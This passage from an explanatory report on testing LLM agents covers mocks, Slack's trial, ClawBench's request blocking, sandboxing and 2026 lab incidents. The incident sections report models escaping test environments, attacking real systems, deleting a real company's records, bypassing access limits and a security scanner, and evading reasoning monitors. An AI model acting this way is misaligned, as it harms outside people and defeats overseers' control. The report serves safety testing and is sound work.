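The model Qwen-3 VL 8B completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of the tasks, depending on the version, when it worked from screenshots with numbered labels on the buttons and links. When it read the page's code instead, it completed between 20.4% and 27.8%, and much of that variation could be due to chance. Training on one design also carried over poorly to others. A text-only model trained on the oldest version completed 23.0% of the tasks on that version but only 9.7% on a modern one with features such as pop-up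 advertisements.

These results suggest that agents working from screenshots, as many do on real applications, are especially sensitive to redesigns. But the versions span decades of web design, while a tester usually wants to know the effect of a recent change, such as last week's update to Gmail, which is likely to be much smaller. The models were also far weaker than current commercial ones, and the rebuilt sites, like other copies, lack real bot defences.

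A resettable copy of the current application is closer to what most testers need. Emelyanov and colleagues use sites they control, so they can change how a single element works, such as a date picker, and leave everything else alone. If the agent then fails more often, the date picker is the likely reason. But even a perfect copy removes only the variation caused by the application. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses ten mock websites that always respond the same way to the same actions, but the paper warns that full runs may still differ because of the model or the service that runs it. The copy also needs updating whenever the real site changes.

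A tester can also remove the model's variation by replacing the model with prepared answers. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services do this. The replacement, called a mock, accepts the same calls as the real model but returns answers the tester has written. The harness records each tool call, and the test checks the record.

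One of their tests is for an assistant for drivers. The tester writes the model's first few turns, where the model offers to examine the car, calls two tools and reports that everything is fine. The real model then takes over, and the driver asks for winter tyres next Monday. The test passes if the agent looks up the available appointments and books the right one for the right reason. Without these mocked turns, the tester would have to repeat the conversation until the model happened to reach this point.

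If the mock supplies every answer, the test is fast, costs almost nothing and should give the same result each time. In the email example, a mock that always returns the same request to send a reply could reveal that the harness puts the reply in the wrong thread. But the test would miss that the real model signs its emails "[your name]", because the tester wrote the mock's output in advance.

Kohl and colleagues report that their tests executed 96% of the driver assistant's code. This helps find ordinary programming errors, but the figure doesn't cover the model, which makes most of an agent's decisions. The researchers acknowledge that such tests can't find every error, and recommend running them first and testing the whole agent only if they pass. Their evidence for lower costs and faster debugging comes from their developers' impressions rather than a measured comparison.

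### Slack's trial of an agent as the tester

Slack's *Agentic Testing* provides some of the best public evidence on what repeated runs with a testing agent cost. In this trial, an agent tested Slack's own messaging application, which is not itself an LLM agent. The results therefore show how reliable an agent is as a testing tool, but they don't measure how well anyone can test an LLM agent.

Slack's engineers ran more than 200 tests in workspaces that contained no real customer data. A shorter test involved replying to a message in a thread, and a longer one involved searching for messages and moving through the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 operated the browser either through a continuous connection or through separate commands that each had to read the page again. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote conventional test scripts from the same test descriptions.

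| Method | Failed, thread reply | Failed, search | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a continuous browser connection | 0% | about 12% | 5–8 minutes |
| Agent with separate browser commands | about 12% | about 20% | 9–11 minutes |
| Script written by an agent | about 8% | about 48% | about 3 minutes, including writing the script |

The two agent methods used the same model and the same application, so the difference in their failure rates seems to come from the tools they used. Slack attributes many of the failures with separate commands to sign-in problems, timeouts and unstable sessions. But each failure rate is based on about 40 runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

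Failures like these matter a great deal when the software under test is itself an agent. If the testing agent fails in 12% of runs, and the tester counts those runs against an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the agent will seem to succeed about 79% of the time. That is roughly the drop that 196 runs per version could detect, even though the agent hasn't changed. More runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error, so the tester first has to identify the testing agent's failures and separate them from the results.

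At $15–30 each, 196 agent-driven runs would cost between $2,940 and $5,880. Most of this cost came from repeated text, because every step sent the whole conversation to the model again. The agent took about 40 steps with a continuous connection and about 85 with separate commands. Slack had not tried to reduce the cost, and cheaper models or better handling of repeated text would probably lower it.

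The agents also followed exactly the same sequence of actions in only about 20% of runs. Varying the actions helps when a button has moved, but makes a failure harder to reproduce. A finished script ran in 32 to 45 seconds and did the same thing each time. Slack therefore recommends scripts for frequent checks of known features, and agents for exploring complicated behaviour, investigating tests that fail only sometimes, and reproducing bugs users report.

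## Preventing harm to real systems during tests

Slack's engineers could tolerate failed runs because the agent worked in their own application, in workspaces without real customer data. A tester who runs the email test on Gmail, or sends an agent to a shop's website, controls only part of the environment. If ProxyAI sends the Q3 projections to a stranger, the tester can empty the sent folder before the next run, but the stranger still has the email. Similarly, an order placed during a test may make a restaurant start cooking, and a booking may take its last free table.

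On a live service, an agent can do harm even when it succeeds. A correctly completed application for a flat wastes the landlord's time if nobody intends to rent it. ClawBench's judge passed 215 runs. Without a safeguard, these could have created up to 215 sham orders, bookings and applications.

Repeating a test increases the harm it can do. Detecting a fall in success from 90% to 80% takes about 392 runs across the two versions of an agent. In ClawsBench, the simulated office suite, the lowest rate of unsafe actions was 7%. At that rate, about 27 of those 392 runs would be unsafe. Ordinary requests would probably produce fewer, because ClawsBench deliberately gives agents chances to do damage. But ClawsBench's developers can undo all the damage done in the simulation by restoring a database.

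### How ClawBench blocks the final request

A browser sends requests to a website's server. Some requests only fetch a page, while others make a change, such as placing an order. In ClawBench, annotators working with Zhang and colleagues use a human run of each task to identify the one request that would make it final, and the system blocks any matching request from the agent. If the task were to book a table for two, the agent's searches, logins and form-filling would reach the restaurant's website as usual, but the system would block the request to confirm the booking before it left the tester's machine.

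With the block in place, the agent still has to decide whether to submit. Six of the eight models in ClawBench often reached the final confirmation step and then didn't submit. Telling the agent to stop before the last click would be simpler, but it would hide this common failure.

The block worked in all 153 human reference runs and never stopped ordinary navigation. This shows that the software can recognise the requests the annotators chose, but it is weaker evidence about agents, which take routes that people don't. For example, GLM-5 left Zillow for another rental site, where a block written for Zillow would not have recognised a rental application. Even for runs just like the human ones, the failure rate could be as high as about 2%, given only 153 runs.

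At least 104 of the passing agent runs had no blocked request. Under the judge's rules, these runs should have stopped at a permitted point, such as a phone check. In principle, the final request in some of them could instead have missed the blocking pattern and gone through. The recorded traffic would show whether this happened.

The block also ends the test before the restaurant can respond, so testers can't see whether the agent would notice a message that the table was no longer available, or would press the button again and book two tables.

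### Tasks the block can't make safe

Zhang and colleagues describe their safeguard as a "task-scoped safety envelope", not a guarantee that browsing has no side effects. Every request before the final one reaches the website, so any account the agent creates along the way is a real account.

They therefore left out tasks where blocking one request would not be enough, such as paid subscriptions, payments with no safe point at which to intervene, and changes to account settings that they couldn't control. They also left out tasks that required phone codes or government identity checks, and tasks with several irreversible steps in a row.

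A series of steps is hard to test safely. To move a hotel booking, for example, the agent has to cancel the old booking and then make a new one. If the tester blocks only the second request, the agent still cancels the real booking. If the tester blocks the cancellation, the website still shows the old booking, and the agent may never reach the second step. The tester could send back a false confirmation, but every later page would have to match it, so the test would have the same problems with state as an emulated environment.

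The excluded tasks are among those where a user has the most to lose. A high score on ClawBench would therefore be good evidence that an agent can fill in a long form correctly, but not that someone should trust it to change a password or rearrange a trip. It is unclear whether the exclusions raise or lower the scores. Agents would presumably fail most identity checks, but they might find some payments no harder than the purchases already in the benchmark.

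### Accounts, permissions and networks

ClawBench's method needs an annotator for every task. Testers can also limit what the agent is able to reach, whatever the task.

| Safeguard | What it protects | What the agent could still do in the email example |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated account | The user's own mail, files and money | Send the projections to any address in the world |
| Restricted permissions | Anything the agent has no right to change | Send the wrong figures to a permitted address |
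| An isolated network | Everyone outside it | Damage the test mailbox, which the tester can restore |

A dedicated account is the easiest of these to arrange. Anthropic advises people who use Claude in their browser to keep a separate profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. A separate profile also suits testers, but it protects the account owner, not the people the agent writes to.

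To protect those people, the tester can control the email addresses on both ends of the conversation. SpecOps sends all its test messages from one fixed domain, so a reply to David should go to that domain. But if the text of David's message mentions an address at a real company, the agent might write to that address instead. Addresses at example.com are safe because nobody can receive mail there, but they are also a clue that the inbox is a test.

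Restricted permissions can close some of this gap. For example, a company's mail administrator can often limit an account to approved recipients. Permissions are less useful when an agent does a permitted action incorrectly. An agent that needs to send mail can still send a wrong figure, because access rules don't check whether the figures in a message are correct.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, after an incident that summer, OpenAI reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay on whether or not a task needs them. The company also separated its riskier work from the internet so that a break-in at one point would not automatically give wider access.

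Full isolation protects outsiders best, but it rules out testing on Gmail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the strict version for security tests, in which the only outside connection goes to the model, the access keys stay outside the test environment, and the tester verifies the configuration before every evaluation. A tester of an email agent could instead allow a connection only to Gmail, but the agent could then still do anything that Gmail and the account's permissions allow.

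### What happened at the laboratories in 2026

Several incidents occurred in 2026 when such safeguards were missing or failed. The most serious came from security exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. To measure what the model can do, testers usually run these exercises without the safeguards that block attacks in released products.

In September, Anthropic described four cases in which a configuration mistake connected Claude models to the internet during exercises built by the same outside partner. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. In one case, the model published harmful software that ended up on 15 outside systems. In another, a model deleted records at a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. A third model stopped its attack once it realised the systems were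 real. However, when Anthropic reran that case from various points, the model usually carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in the institute's security tests at the time, but no longer is.

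OpenAI's agents, by contrast, escaped from an environment that was supposed to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation in July. Anthropic concluded from OpenAI's disclosure that it had to strengthen its test environments as well as check their settings.

These cases are little help in estimating how often an email agent would harm someone, because the exercises asked models to attack computers and Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) are milder but closer to everyday tasks. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government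 agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

Harm can also go unnoticed for months. One of the four security cases happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Before the incidents were discovered, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, and only after the runs had ended, so these reviews could not protect outsiders during a run.

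### How the laboratories responded

Anthropic paused its security evaluations, then resumed them in August with new rules for itself and its partners. The rules made a sealed environment the default but allowed some evaluations to use the internet if the testers could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of scope. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that after the October cases, Anthropic suspended live web access for all its internal evaluations. It does not appear to have lifted this suspension by early December 2026.

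OpenAI made a similar change to training. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and they found further weaknesses. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Neither company's restriction stops customers from using released models on the web.

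Two of Anthropic's August rules would also help testers working on a smaller scale. The first is to phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, but "You do not have internet access" would then be false, which may lead the model to doubt that what it sees is real.

The second rule is to confirm that the task is possible. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to finish a task that they can't complete as intended. An impossible task mostly produces a misleading score in a sandbox, but on a live account it can also affect other people. For example, if a task requires Q3 projections and the tester forgets to supply them, the agent might write to everyone in the address book to ask for them.

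Anthropic's new monitor blocks an action before it happens if the model seems to be trying to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It then ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike ClawBench's block, it doesn't need an annotator to identify the dangerous request in advance, so it can stop actions that nobody foresaw. But it relies on a classifier, which can be wrong, while ClawBench's block applies a fixed rule.

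### Whether to cut the connection

Cutting off live services protects outsiders but removes the conditions that revealed these failures. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope, a combination that arose by accident on the real internet.

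Still, ordinary live testing would probably have been a poor way to find the problem. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 security runs in which it thought a model might have had internet access. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one, though the rate among runs that were actually online may have been much higher. In the UK institute's exercise, the rate was one in five. The situation seems to matter far more than the number of runs, so a tester gains more by working out which situations are dangerous than by exposing outsiders to thousands of routine tests.

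One argument for isolated testing is that once a tester knows of a dangerous situation, a good copy of it is enough. Anthropic's later experiments partly support this. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation reproduced the failure and showed a difference between models without endangering anyone.

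Copies also allow experiments that would be impossible on a live network. Anthropic edited the records of the original runs to change what the model saw, then let it continue. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when the record contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

Relying on copies has two problems. First, Anthropic built these copies after the incidents, so they show that a copy can reproduce a known failure, but not that it would have revealed an unknown one. Second, in the simulated version, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

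Better copies might even make a model that reaches the real internet by accident more likely to mistake it for a copy. The model that eventually stopped its attack had first tested whether the internet was real, and had wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. That conclusion becomes more reasonable as laboratories build more convincing offline worlds.

Monitored releases can also reveal problems that tests on copies miss. A company can give a new model to its own staff first, watch what it does, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI did this with a model built for long tasks, which worked around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused the internal release, turned the incidents into new tests, and began to monitor whole runs instead of single actions. The release revealed a failure that earlier tests had evidently not prevented,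 but the model was working on real systems at the time.

The evidence that monitors can stop such actions in time is mixed. Anthropic checked its new monitors against the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that its live blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour. It also found that the safeguards in one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Incidents that a monitor's developers already know about are also an easier test than new ones.

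A monitored release moves the risk to outsiders from the test to the first weeks of use, when the model may have its full safeguards but also has real accounts and real work. This seems reasonable if the early release is small and someone can stop the model quickly, but it is harder to defend if harm can go unnoticed for months.

The conflict is much milder for the email test than for a security exercise. A tester can own both John's and David's accounts, limit them to approved addresses, and still use the real Gmail. On a shop's website, the tester doesn't own the stock or the order system, so they have to rely on a block such as ClawBench's or on a copy of the site.
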